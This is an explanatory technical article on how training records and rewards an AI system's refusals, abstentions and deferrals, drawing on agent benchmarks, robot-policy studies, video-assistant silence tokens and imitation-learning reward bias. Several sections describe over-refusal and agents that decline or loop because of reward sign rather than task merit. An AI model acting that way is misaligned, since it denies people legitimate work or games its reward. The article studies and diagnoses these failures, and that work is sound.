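# Is declining to act a learnable skill or the absence of action? How training represents refusal, abstention and deferral

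## What it means to decline, and what would make it a skill

An AI system declines when it refuses a request, says it does not know enough to carry the request out, or hands the decision to someone else. A chatbot declines in words. A software agent, a language model connected to tools such as a booking system or an email account, can also decline by not sending a command. Developers want systems to decline sometimes, because some requests are harmful and many more turn out to be impossible as worded.

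AI systems mostly learn to decline well, or fail to, through training. Training algorithms adjust a system using records of what it observed, what it put out and often a score. Engineers have built some systems that record a decline as an output, like any sentence or command, and others that leave a gap where an output would have been. An algorithm can strengthen or weaken only what the record contains. Whether a system can learn to decline well, or whether declining is just what remains when it does nothing else, therefore depends partly on how declines are recorded and partly on how networks behave under training.

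### One request, three reasons to stop

A traveller tells a software travel agent to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, which has no window seat. Suppose also that the cancellation is irreversible. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar case in *AGENTABSTAIN* to introduce a benchmark for agents.

A sensible agent looks at the seat map before it cancels anything, finds no window seat and leaves the booking alone. Up to this point its conduct is the same whatever its reason for stopping. The reason decides which word applies:

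- The agent *refuses* if it stops because the task should not be done. Cancelling now would leave the traveller with no flight at all.
- It *abstains* if it stops because it lacks the information to do the task correctly. Perhaps the traveller cares more about leaving early than about the window, and nothing in the request settles that.
- It *defers* if it passes the decision on, by asking the traveller to choose or by sending the case to a human booking clerk.

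*Declining* covers all of these. One message can combine two of them ("I have not cancelled, because there is no window seat; would an aisle do?"), and researchers use the terms loosely. Liu and colleagues, for instance, use "abstention" for refusing, asking a question and holding back an action.

An apology after the fact differs from a proper decline, though the wording may be identical. If the agent cancels the traveller's flight, then finds no seat on another and politely explains that it cannot complete the rebooking, the traveller is left without a flight.

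### Episodes, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The rule that maps what a system observes to what it puts out is its *policy*. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and what it computes is a set of probabilities. Suppose that the travel agent has just seen the full seat map, and that its policy gives 99% to sending the cancel command anyway and 1% to telling the traveller that the request cannot be met. The software draws one output from those odds and carries it out. (In a language model each draw is strictly a single token, a word or part of a word, and a command or message is a string of them. Treating the whole message as one output keeps the arithmetic simple.)

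One run from the request to the finish is an *episode*. Along the way the designers' scoring rule produces *rewards*, which are just numbers, and in language-model training there is often only one, at the end. The *return* from step *t* is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, usually with later ones counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The *value* of a situation is the average return that the policy obtains from it. If a correct decline earns 1 and a stranded traveller earns 0, the value of facing the full seat map is 0.01 for the policy above.

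An episode ends when it reaches a *terminal state*. No reward comes after that, so the value of a terminal state is zero by definition. This is a bookkeeping convention, but it affects any system in which declining ends the episode.

### The same decline, recorded in three ways

An *abstain action* is a distinct output for declining a task, with its own reward. Suppose the agent sees that there is no window seat and leaves the booking alone. A designer can represent this choice by giving the agent a command that means "I decline this task", perhaps with a field for the reason. The log then records the command just as it would a cancellation, and the scoring rule can assign a reward to it. The run can continue after the agent declines. For example, the traveller may reply that an aisle seat is fine, and the agent can then carry on.

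Alternatively, the decline is the end of the episode. The log contains the seat-map lookup, followed by a terminal state. Any reward has to come with that last transition. Whatever the traveller says next falls outside the episode, so the algorithm never connects it with the decision to stop.

The remaining option is a *null output*, which changes nothing, such as a "no-op" command, a token that stands for silence, or an empty string. The booking stays as it was, and the episode continues. At the next step the agent has the same seat map and the same incentive to cancel, so holding off for ten steps means producing the null output ten times. An engineer reading the log afterwards will also have trouble telling a decline from a pause while a slow tool responds. Partly for this kind of reason, Liu and colleagues require an explicit refusal or a question rather than a silent halt.

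These forms can overlap, since many systems have a decline command that also ends the episode. But labeling an action as declining and having it end the episode are separate design decisions, and they affect training differently. The label gives the algorithm something to reward, while ending the episode determines what the agent forgoes by declining, because it cuts off every later reward, positive or negative.

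*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which outputs in an episode earned the reward. This is easy when a single decline entry is followed by a reward, but harder when ten identical null outputs come before it, since perhaps only one of them kept the agent from doing damage.

### From rewards to changed weights

A *policy gradient* method turns scores into adjustments of the network's weights. For each output that the policy produced, the algorithm computes the direction in which to nudge the weights so as to make that output more probable in that situation. It then scales the nudge by the output's *advantage*, which is how much better the output did than the average for the same situation. In symbols, with π for the policy, θ for its weights, s for the situation, a for the output and A for the advantage, the update follows the average of

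Σ_t A_t · ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t).

A positive advantage makes the output more likely next time, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero leaves its likelihood unchanged.

To compute an advantage the algorithm needs an estimate of the average. Older methods train a second network to predict it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, instead has the model attempt the same request several times and compares the attempts with each other:

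A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the travel agent makes four attempts. Three strand the traveller and earn 0, and one declines and earns 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the attempt that declined gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. This pushes the agent strongly towards declining. In the basic form of the method, every output in an attempt shares that attempt's advantage. If an attempt sensibly checks the seat map but then cancels anyway, the method marks down both steps.

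Learning to decline also depends on *exploration*, which means trying outputs whose reward is not yet known. If a policy declines 1% of the time, about 96% of groups of four outputs will contain no decline (0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96). In those groups every output scores 0, so every advantage is zero and the algorithm learns nothing about declining, no matter how large the reward for it is.

Developers usually add a *KL penalty*, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training then maximises the reward minus β times the divergence between the current policy and the starting model. Suppose training raises the travel agent's rate of declining from 1% to 50%. The divergence is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.6. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.16 and the average reward rises by 0.49, so the change raises the overall objective.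 With β at 1, the penalty is 1.6 and the same change lowers it. The penalty therefore keeps the policy closer to the starting model's behaviour, which discourages declining if that model rarely declined.

Those starting habits generally come from imitation. In *behaviour cloning*, called supervised fine-tuning when applied to language models, people collect examples of good conduct and the algorithm raises the probability of each demonstrated output by minimising −Σ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) over the examples. The method uses no reward or trial and error, and it has no direct way to mark an output as bad. So the policy learns to decline from examples of declining, which exist only if somebody wrote them down. A human clerk who sees the full seat map and does nothing may leave no trace in the data.

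### Whether refraining is something one does

Psychologists and philosophers faced the same puzzle much earlier. Behaviour analysts teach the dead man's test, a rule of thumb that anything a dead man can do is not behaviour. In the ABA Newsletter in 1991, Keith Allen and Raymond Miltenberger granted that the rule keeps students from trying to "reinforce dry pants" in toilet training. But they objected to applying it to children whom therapists had taught to lie still at the dentist's. A dead man can lie still, so the test would not count this as behaviour, but the children had to keep it up through continuous activity that one could in principle measure.

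Logicians of agency define refraining by a choice rather than a movement. Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, restates work with Michael Perloff in which to refrain from something is to "see to it that" you do not see to it. This requires a real alternative, which a sleeper lacks. *Seeing to it that*, course notes from Ruhr University Bochum, gives the example of a student who slacks off. She does not refrain from making it rain, because she could never have done so. By the same reasoning, a travel agent with no cancel command does not refrain from cancelling.

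I would not lean on the logic further than that, and neither did its author.

Belnap grouped the action of programs with that of starter motors, as action only in a broad, mechanical sense. Whether a network chooses anything remains an open question. The requirement that another action be possible is still useful, because engineers can check for it.

### Four tests of skill

A skill can be taught and improved through training, is applied in the right cases, and is not lost as soon as training moves on to something else. These properties can all be measured. If declining is instead only the absence of action, it should behave like a remainder, rising when other outputs become less likely and falling when they recover.

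If declining is a learned skill, raising the reward for a correct decline should make the policy decline more often in the cases that the reward covers. But because probabilities sum to one, an algorithm that makes the cancel command less likely must make something else more likely, and the null output may become more likely without being rewarded. Good evidence would therefore show declining rise by more than other outputs that training left alone. A hard-coded filter that blocks cancellations when the seat map is full may be an excellent safeguard, but it does not count as a skill the policy has learned.

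A policy can raise this rate by declining everything, so a test also needs to check whether it can distinguish near-identical cases. In a *paired test*, the travel agent gets the same request twice, once with seat 14A free and once with no window seat available, and scores only if it rebooks in the first case and declines in the second. A policy that always acts or always declines scores zero. One that declines at random with probability p, regardless of the seat map, gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter. Two simpler measures are also useful, *coverage*, the share of cases in which the system acts or answers, and *over-refusal*, declining a case that it should have handled. Neither can replace the paired score, since a system can have sensible coverage and still decline the wrong cases.

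Agents also need to decline partway through a task. The request to the travel agent looks harmless at first, and the reason to stop appears only after the seat lookup. The agent then has to abandon its plan before the cancellation. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a confidence score at the final step comes too late to help, and that reliability must be estimated during the run to guide the next step. They add that whether acting differently now would change the outcome is a more useful quantity for control than the likelihood of failure. In the travel example, acting differently would change the outcome before the cancel command but not after it, even though the chance of getting a window seat is nil at both points.

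The last test is whether declining persists through further training. Suppose developers teach the travel agent to decline properly, then train it for another month on hotel bookings, with no examples of declining and no reward for it. They can then check whether it still leaves the flight alone. Some loss would prove little, because networks also lose ordinary abilities when they are trained on something else. The fair comparison is with something else the agent learned at the same time, such as reading a seat map. If declining fades much faster, it was a weaker kind of learning, even if the agent scored well on it when the original training ended.

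## Doing nothing as an output: no-ops, silence tokens and holding still

Policies trained by behaviour cloning tend to produce the null output too often or too rarely, even though demonstrators' frequent inactivity makes it look like the easiest form of declining to learn. When trained on raw recordings, they tend to do nothing far more often than the people they imitate. Removing the pauses from the recordings tends to produce policies that act even when nobody has asked for anything.

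### Why copying people produces too much waiting

If a game reads the keyboard and mouse twenty times a second and a policy outputs a no-op with probability p at every reading, the average wait for a real action is 1/(1 − p) steps, counting the step on which it comes. The wait is about 1.5 steps at p = 0.35, which is too short to notice, but 20 steps, or one second, at p = 0.95.

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) cloned a policy from about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft gameplay video, using a second network to infer the players' keystrokes from the video. Doing nothing (the null action) was the most common human action, at 35% of the total. Some players were waiting for something in the game to finish, some were pausing between actions, and some had gone to get a glass of water. In the cloned policy, the null action's share was often above 95%.

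A likely reason is that a no-op leaves the view almost unchanged, so the policy receives nearly the same picture and produces nearly the same odds again. A player eventually moves for a reason the picture doesn't show, such as having finished thinking or come back from getting water. The network can only learn how often people start moving in scenes that look like this one, and its errors in estimating that rate do not cancel out.

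Some made-up rates show why. Suppose players begin a pause after 5% of their active steps and end it after 9.3% of their idle ones. Activity then lasts 20 steps on average and a pause about 11, so null outputs make up 35% of the total. Now suppose the clone's estimate of the 9.3% is ten times too low in half of the scenes, where a pause then lasts about 108 steps, and ten times too high in the rest, where it lasts about one. The average pause rises to 54 steps and the null share to 73%, because an overestimate can shorten a pause by ten steps at most, while an underestimate can lengthen it by about a hundred. The problem is worse if the software always picks the most probable output instead of sampling, because the clone then never leaves a motionless scene in which waiting is more likely than not.

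Baker and colleagues dealt with this by deleting null frames from the training data, which generally helped and raised every crafting rate they compared. But a version of the policy that predicted each key separately still produced many null actions, even though its training data contained none. Suppose that in some situation half of the players move forward and attack, while the other half move left and drop an item. A policy that treats the keys as independent can do no better than press each of the four keys with probability one half, so it will press none of them one time in sixteen, although no player ever did that. In this case, doing nothing was what remained when every key happened to come out as "off". Predicting the keys jointly produced far fewer nulls.

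### An arm that never starts

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested the effect of idle frames on a physical robot. An operator recorded 225 demonstrations of a low-cost arm putting a green ball into a basket, and each recording began with an idle period, typically 2.8 seconds, before the operator moved. Cowling trained Diffusion Policy, a method that generates a short sequence of movements by removing noise from a random one, on up to 200 of these demonstrations. The arm failed to start in 106 of 110 episodes. After Cowling cut the idle period from the same demonstrations and retrained, the arm failed to start in 15 of 150 episodes, nine of which came from models trained on only 12 demonstrations. The commands themselves stayed within a few degrees of the starting pose, so the motors were not at fault.

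The arm froze because the network had turned the most common response to the starting view, holding still, into nearly its only one. Faithful copying of the demonstrations would not have done this. The policy carries out 24 commands, which take 0.8 seconds, before the software computes new ones. About 29% of the 24-command windows that begin inside a 2.8-second idle opening run past its end and so include some movement. A policy that started moving with that probability at each attempt would almost certainly be moving well before the 30-second limit.

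The size of the effect is uncertain. Cowling tested the two sets of models on different days, and not all of their random seeds matched. A fresh untrimmed model, tested alongside the trimmed ones, still failed to start in 9 of 10 episodes, so a change in the equipment probably doesn't explain the difference. But two more untrimmed models, trained with a running average of the weights, failed to start in only 8 of 20. Brighter light also raised the number of starts for five untrimmed models from 2 in 50 to 16 in 50.

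Policies trained on the same data do not all freeze. Cowling also trained ACT, a smaller network trained from scratch, and two *vision-language-action* (VLA) policies, SmolVLA and π0.5. VLA policies are pretrained networks that map camera images and a written instruction to robot movements. With the idle openings left in the data, SmolVLA failed to start in 94 of 200 episodes, while ACT and π0.5 started in all 610 of theirs. The difference may come from how far ahead each policy predicts. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict about 1.6 seconds of movement, so for the first frames of most demonstrations the whole target is to stay still. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds, and most of its targets include the start of movement. This explanation fits three of the four policies, but not π0.5, which predicts as far ahead as SmolVLA and never froze.

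The SmolVLA results also distinguish readiness to start from skill at the task. At 200 demonstrations, four training runs that differed only in random seed failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of 10 episodes. Cowling found no clear difference in how often the four runs succeeded once the arm was moving.

### What the filter throws away

Deleting idle frames has a precise effect on what a policy can learn. Let n(s) be the share of demonstrators who do nothing in situation s, and let q(a | s) be the distribution of actions among the rest. Cloning the full record teaches the policy to output

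- a no-op with probability n(s), and
- each action a with probability (1 − n(s)) · q(a | s).

If engineers delete every no-op, only q(a | s) remains, so the policy learns what people do when they act but not whether they act. When everyone waits in a situation, such as while a furnace smelts ore, n(s) is 1 and the deletion leaves no frames. The network then has to extrapolate from situations in which somebody acted.

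A gentler approach is to infer a pause's purpose from its length, but short pauses are worth keeping in some datasets and long ones in others. Baker and colleagues compared deleting all no-ops with deleting only runs of at least 3 or at least 21 frames. The 3-frame version, which keeps the brief gaps between keystrokes and drops longer breaks, did slightly better than the others, although they discovered this only after training their largest models on data with no no-ops. Park, Cho and Ahn (2025), in *CrafterDojo*, did the reverse in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. About half of the actions in their demonstrations were no-ops. They deleted runs shorter than 20 steps and everything the player did while asleep, but kept the other long runs because removing every no-op hindered strategic waiting, such as sheltering from monsters. No-ops fell to 3.0% of the data and the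 policy improved.

The difference probably comes from the demonstrators. In Crafter they were policies trained by reinforcement learning, which do not take breaks, so a long pause was more likely to serve a purpose. A human player who pauses for a long time may have left the keyboard. Neither rule takes into account why the demonstrator was waiting, which a recording of keystrokes does not show.

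Robot policies can act even when they have been given no task. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language-action (VLA) policies in a simulated kitchen with a blank instruction. Standard training pairs every instruction with a demonstration of the task, and some developers also remove the motionless steps, so the policies had seen no example in which holding still was correct. All six started moving in every episode. Five of them completed some task, such as turning on the stove, in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. Adding an opening line that told the robot to stay still unless it had a task did not stop any of the six.

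Jang and colleagues then added the missing examples. They retrained one policy so that each training sample had a 15% chance of having its instruction replaced with a blank, a neutral sentence or random letters, and its correct output changed to staying still. Across three training runs, the policy no longer completed any task or touched any object when given such inputs. It still completed 91.5% to 95.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 92.5% for a version trained without the extra samples. But the arm reliably stayed in place in only one of the three runs, and tended to drift in the other two. In all three, the policy still acted when the instruction named an absent object or an action the robot could not perform. The added examples had taught the policy not to attempt a task when the instruction did not contain one, which is easier than recognising a task it cannot do.

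### Silence as a token

Video assistants face the same problem about once a second. Suppose a user points a camera at a pan and says, "Tell me when the water boils." The assistant should say nothing while the water simmers, speak once when it boils, and then stay quiet. A language model normally produces text whenever its turn comes, so developers had to give it a way to take a turn without speaking.

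*AURA* (Lu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) cuts the video into short chunks, for instance of one second, and presents each chunk to the model as a user message. Every message gets a reply, and when there is nothing to say, the reply in the training data is a special silence token. Training can raise or lower the probability of this token as it would for any word. AURA's successor, described in *Beyond Answering* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026), adds a "respond" token that opens every spoken reply. Whether to speak thus becomes a choice between two tokens at a known position, and a silent turn takes a single step to generate.

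An explicit token does not make the data less lopsided. In Li and colleagues' three training stages, silence was the correct choice in 94.9% to 96.7% of cases.

If silence is right in 96% of seconds, the model cannot yet tell which, and every token counts equally, the training loss is lowest when the model gives silence a probability of 0.96 everywhere. Software that picks the more probable token will then never speak unless something in the video multiplies the odds of speaking by more than 24. The model can also learn to repeat its previous token, since its own earlier tokens are part of its input. In a clip with 24 silent seconds and one reply somewhere in the middle, this rule is wrong only at the reply and at the return to silence. But an assistant that starts out silent and follows the rule will stay silent for good, as in the Minecraft loop, with the repeated token taking the place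 of the unchanged view.

The usual remedy is to give tokens different weights. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Streaming Video in the Wild*, minimise

L(θ) = −(1/|A|) · Σ_{j ∈ A} w_j · log p_θ(y_j | y_{<j}),

where A is the set of positions in the assistant's turns that training scores, y_j is the correct token at position j, and y_{<j} is everything before it. The weight w_j depends on the token's role:

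- 1 for the first silence token in a run
- 0.8 for each further silence token in that run
- 1.5 for the token that opens a response
- 1 for everything else, such as the words of the reply.

If the assistant is silent for three seconds, speaks, and is silent for two more, the control tokens have weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.8 for the first silence, 1.5 for speaking, and 1 and 0.8 for the second silence. The first silence token after a reply keeps its full weight because it marks the decision to stop talking. Later ones have less weight because they mostly continue the silence.

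This is a fairly mild correction. In the example with 96% silence, and treating all silences as repeats, a model that cannot tell the cases apart now does best by giving speech a probability of

(1.5 × 0.04) / (1.5 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.96) ≈ 0.07

instead of 0.04. Evidence from the video has to multiply the odds by about 13 before the model speaks, where previously it needed 24. Li and colleagues go further. They average the loss over silence tokens and over respond tokens separately and count the two averages equally, so that a model with no evidence does best at fifty-fifty. They also multiply each control token's loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the model already gives to the correct choice. A silence predicted with 95% confidence then counts for only 0.25% of its original loss, which stops thousands of easy seconds from drowning out the few hard ones.

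Giving silence too little weight can also make a model talk too much. Yao and colleagues tried weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for repeated silences, and overall performance rose with the weight, apparently because the model made fewer mistimed responses. At a weight of 1, they report, it stayed silent too often on tasks that call for frequent speech, such as live commentary. Their trained model scored 45.8 on question answering, against 10.8 for the model they started from running in the same software. However, that score is a weak measure of restraint because it penalizes a mistimed reply only a tenth as much as a missed answer.

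### Timely speech against correct silence

Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *InteractionBench*, score the two obligations separately. Their benchmark has 1,060 interactions over 812 videos, and each required reply has a marked moment at which the video first contains enough evidence for it. *Timing accuracy* gives full credit for a reply at that moment, falling steadily to nothing if the reply comes five seconds late. *Silence compliance* counts premature and repeated replies, as

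100 × (1 − unnecessary replies / required replies),

with a floor of zero. If the assistant should report three events and does so with one repetition, it gets 67. With three repetitions it gets nothing.

Most systems that speak on time also speak when they should not. Song and colleagues connected Qwen3-VL-8B, an ordinary vision-language model, to software that prompted it once a second to decide whether to speak. The model scored 77.8 for timing and 10.9 for silence. JoyAI-VL, which its developers built for live interaction with explicit silence and response tokens, scored 66.8 and 29.2. Human volunteers scored 74.7 for silence. Some agent systems did much better than the simpler models, but they took around half a minute to decide for each second of video. No system fast enough to keep up with the video scored above 40 on both measures.

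Low silence scores might reflect a general tendency to talk, which a developer could reduce. Song and colleagues tested this by deleting replies at random from the output of four systems. Silence improved but timing got worse, because the deletions removed good replies along with bad ones. Changing VideoLLM-online's response threshold produced a similar trade-off. When they instead deleted only premature replies, repetitions and false alarms, silence compliance rose to 100 with no loss of timing. This method requires knowing the right answers, so it couldn't be used in deployment, but it shows that the systems already produce enough timely replies and lack a way to choose which of the others to withhold. Like a response threshold, the token weights in the previous section directly affect only how likely speech is overall, so the network still has to learn from the video when to speak.

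The benchmark's strictest check resembles the paired test for the travel agent. Each of its 53 suites uses one video that contains both events the assistant should count and near misses that only look like them, such as a throw that does not quite score. To pass, a system must respond in time to at least one real event and stay quiet after every near miss. JoyAI-VL passed 22.6% of the suites, and the best open-weight system passed 26.4%. A version of Qwen3-VL-8B that received no video failed every suite, even though it spoke on only 1.4% of the streams in which the requested event never happened. JoyAI-VL spoke on 89.9% of those streams.

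All six open models polled in this way became quieter when Song and colleagues kept earlier frames and replies in the conversation instead of starting afresh each second. Some of the repetition therefore came from having no record of what the assistant had already said. When they ran Qwen3-VL-8B inside JoyAI-VL's control software, silence compliance on a shared set of items fell from 25.9 to 11.0. This suggests that most of JoyAI-VL's modest restraint comes from the trained model rather than the software around it.

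### Stopping a task that is already under way

A policy can learn not to start a task without learning to stop partway through it. In the usual test, developers train a robot not to do a certain task, then request the task and count how often the robot completes it. A count of zero could mean that the policy has learned to stop at any point, or only that it no longer makes the first move and so never reaches the states in which stopping would be hard.

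Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind AGENTABSTAIN, separated these possibilities in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* by switching policies during a task. In simulation, the original, unrestricted policy begins the prohibited task. Partway through, the software hands control to the retrained policy, leaving the arm and objects in place. The early takeover comes ten control steps after the gripper first receives a command to close. The mid-task takeover comes halfway between that moment and completion. Every method starts from the same set of saved states, so differences in outcome come from the policy.

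Liu and colleagues compared several ways of suppressing a task. Gradient ascent trains the policy to make larger errors on demonstrations of the prohibited task, and gradient difference adds ordinary training on the permitted ones. NPO-RT makes the prohibited actions less likely in a more controlled way. RMU scrambles the network's internal representation of the prohibited inputs, while VLA-Forget edits selected parts of the network. Refusal fine-tuning teaches the policy to return the arm to its home position instead. The table gives average percentages over three groups of tasks. Its fourth column covers drops and other physical incidents after takeover.

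| Method | Finishes prohibited task from the start | Finishes it after takeover | Physical incidents | Completes permitted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 98.1 | 99.7 | 12.1 | 95.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1 | 12.2 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 11.7 | 27.5 | 40.4 |
| NPO-RT | 1.5 | 31.9 | 19.9 | 95.9 |
| RMU | 39.9 | 50.6 | 14.4 | 97.5 |
| VLA-Forget | 0.4 | 30.9 | 20.3 | 72.9 |
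| Refusal fine-tuning | 0.2 | 11.6 | 4.1 | 87.8 |
| SAFI | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 94.6 |

NPO-RT would pass an ordinary evaluation. It almost never completes the prohibited task from the start and it keeps the permitted skills, yet it finishes nearly a third of the tasks that somebody else has begun. The two gradient methods finish fewer of them, but in almost every episode they send commands at the limits of the controller, which is closer to thrashing about than to stopping. (The incident column needs some care. In one group of tasks, all of the original policy's incidents happened while it was successfully delivering an item to a basket.)

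Refusal fine-tuning does better on average but badly in two cases. The fine-tuned policy never turned on the stove when it ran from the start, but it did so in 97.5% of early takeovers and all mid-task takeovers. With a wine bottle in the gripper, it never completed the forbidden placement, but 65% of mid-task takeovers ended in an incident such as a drop. The training demonstrations for the stove stopped before the arm touched anything, which may be why the policy had no alternative action after that point.

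#### Holding as a taught response

In State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), Liu and colleagues teach holding still by demonstration. They take the recordings of the prohibited task, keep the images and the instruction, and replace every action with a command to stay put. The arm's position and orientation don't change, and the gripper repeats its current command, so a hand holding a bottle keeps holding it.

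Staying put is not the same as outputting zeros. The policy's outputs are rescaled numbers, and a movement of zero in coordinate j corresponds to

h_j = 2 · (0 − low_j) / (high_j − low_j) − 1,

where low_j and high_j are roughly the extremes of that movement in the original data. If a joint coordinate ranged from −0.2 to 0.6, standing still would be −0.5, and an output of 0 would move the arm by 0.2. Opening the gripper would be no safer as a default, since it drops whatever the robot is carrying. A robot's null output is therefore a particular command that depends on the robot's state, and the policy has to compute it.

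Training minimises the sum of two errors,

L(θ) = E_prohibited |π_θ(x) − hold(x)| + E_permitted |π_θ(x) − a|,

where x is what the policy receives, a is the demonstrated action, and each term averages over its own set of recordings. SAFI reduced completion after takeover from 99.7% to 1.3%, with no recorded drops or falls. In the two groups of tasks where Liu and colleagues tracked the object in the gripper, it ended up 3.1 cm from where it had been at takeover, on average, and the gripper was still touching it in 97.3% of episodes.

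They also removed each half of the objective in turn. With only the permitted tasks, the policy still completed the prohibited ones in at least 99.7% of takeovers, so more practice on other tasks did not weaken the habit. With only the holding examples, it stopped almost every prohibited task but completed none of the permitted ones, down from 99.2% and 94.2% in the two groups of tasks. It had learned to hold still regardless of the instruction, and would score zero on a paired test. With both terms, the policy completed 96.9% and 93.1% of the permitted tasks.

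Another comparison comes closest to showing whether a robot that learns to suppress a task also learns to stop it. Liu and colleagues trained one version with holding examples only from before the gripper closed. In the ordinary test, this version suppressed the task from the start, so it never needed to stop. After takeover, it completed the prohibited task in 100% of episodes in one group and 98.7% in the other. When they spread the same number of holding examples over the whole recording, completion fell to 0.6% in both groups. The improvement therefore came from covering the states in which the robot would have to stop, not from more training on holding. The difference between declining at the outset and stopping in time also matters for software agents, whose next step may be irreversible.

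SAFI's holding response sometimes failed even in simulation, mostly on one task in which a bowl stands between a plate and a small dish. The policy completed it in 27.5% of mid-task takeovers. Doubling the observation time raised this to 37.5% and cut the share of episodes in which the gripper still touched the bowl from 72.5% to 32.5%. Liu and colleagues trained with a single random seed and did not test whether the response survives later training, a known weakness of refusals in language models. They also chose only tasks in which a scripted hold was safe. A robot with an unstable load may have to put it down before it can stop, which takes a sequence of movements that SAFI does not train the policy to perform.

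## Declining as the end of an episode

When declining ends the episode, the agent receives no further reward. Training then favours declining if the rest of the episode would have earned less than zero in total, which may have little to do with whether the agent should do the task.

### What an early exit is worth

Suppose an agent has 20 steps left and a 50% chance of finishing the task, which earns a reward of 1. The designers also subtract 0.1 per step to discourage delay. Ignoring discounting, continuing is worth 20 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 1 = −1.5. Declining is worth 0, so the agent declines. It would decline even if success were certain, because continuing would then be worth −1.

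If the designers instead give the agent a reward of 0.1 per step, perhaps as a bonus for well-formed commands, continuing is worth 2.5. It is still worth 2.0 if the task is hopeless, so the agent never quits.

More generally, with n steps left, a reward of c per step and a probability p of success, continuing beats declining when n·c + p > 0. If c is −0.02, the agent declines when its chance of success is below 20% with 10 steps left, 40% with 20 (as in this example) and 80% with 40. It can therefore decline a long task that would probably succeed and attempt a short one that would probably fail. With no step reward, continuing is worth p, so declining is never better and ties only when p is zero.

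When every episode has the same fixed length, adding a constant to each step's reward does not change which policy is best, because every episode gains the same total. It can change the best policy once the agent can end the episode. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* for an idealised agent that knows its environment and always takes the action with the highest expected return. They showed that ending an episode has the same value as entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. An agent whose rewards are never negative therefore avoids any action certain to end the episode if some other action has a positive expected return. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes an action certain to end the episode whenever one is available. They were writing about an agent's own termination, but the proof applies equally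 to a decline command that ends the episode.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that a language model's response ends when the model emits an end-of-sequence token, so the policy sets the length of its own episode. Most reinforcement learning on language models has no step rewards, but length penalties can have a similar effect. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, penalizes a response more the further it runs past a set length. On a problem that the model almost never solves, a short refusal avoids this penalty and gives up very little expected reward.

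### Survival bias and termination bias

In imitation learning, the sign of the rewards can come from a formula that nobody chose for its effect on stopping. *Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the policy. The policy then learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for steps that look more like the expert's. Two common rewards are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive.

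The first produces *survival bias*, a tendency to prolong the episode, and the second produces *termination bias*, a tendency to end it. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates survival bias with an expert who walks from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A policy that steps back from 2 to 1 once before finishing receives almost no reward for the backward step, but it is rewarded twice for walking from 1 to 2. If the discriminator has adapted fully to this policy, D is 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2 and 2/3 for the step to the goal, so the rewards are 0.69 and 1.10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the detour has a return of 2.44.

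Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculated when an agent gets more reward from looping endlessly than from finishing. With a perfect discriminator that gives a fixed reward for each expert action and none otherwise, this happens once the discount factor exceeds about 0.618, and most training uses a value close to 1.

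These biases can be mistaken for learning. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so that every step received the same positive reward and the demonstrations had no influence. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the policy still reached about a third of the expert's score. Similarly, an agent trained with negative rewards on tasks that it should mostly refuse could seem to have learned which ones to refuse, even if it ended every episode at the first opportunity.

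*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two diagnostic tasks designed to detect this. In both, the agent can move between two states for up to 10 steps or leave early through a terminal state. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave. An algorithm with a fixed bias toward staying or leaving does well on one task and badly on the other, as a policy that always declines would in a paired test.

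Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of GAIL. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third did the opposite. An algorithm that learns rewards from comparisons between pairs of clips varied between expert and random performance across training runs. The clips it compared were the same length and had the same total reward, so the comparisons contained no information and the agent kept whatever reward function it started with. The developers of imitation, a software library for such methods, warn in its documentation that evaluations can be deeply misleading when episodes end on a condition, because the ending reveals a good deal about the reward.

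### Giving the ending a learned value

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to stop assuming that the ending is worth zero. After the last real step T, the agent enters an *absorbing state*, s_a, which it never leaves, and the discriminator learns a reward for being there. The return from the last step becomes

R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + Σ_{t=T+1}^{∞} γ^{t−T} · r(s_a, ·) = r(s_T, a_T) + γ · r(s_a, ·) / (1 − γ).

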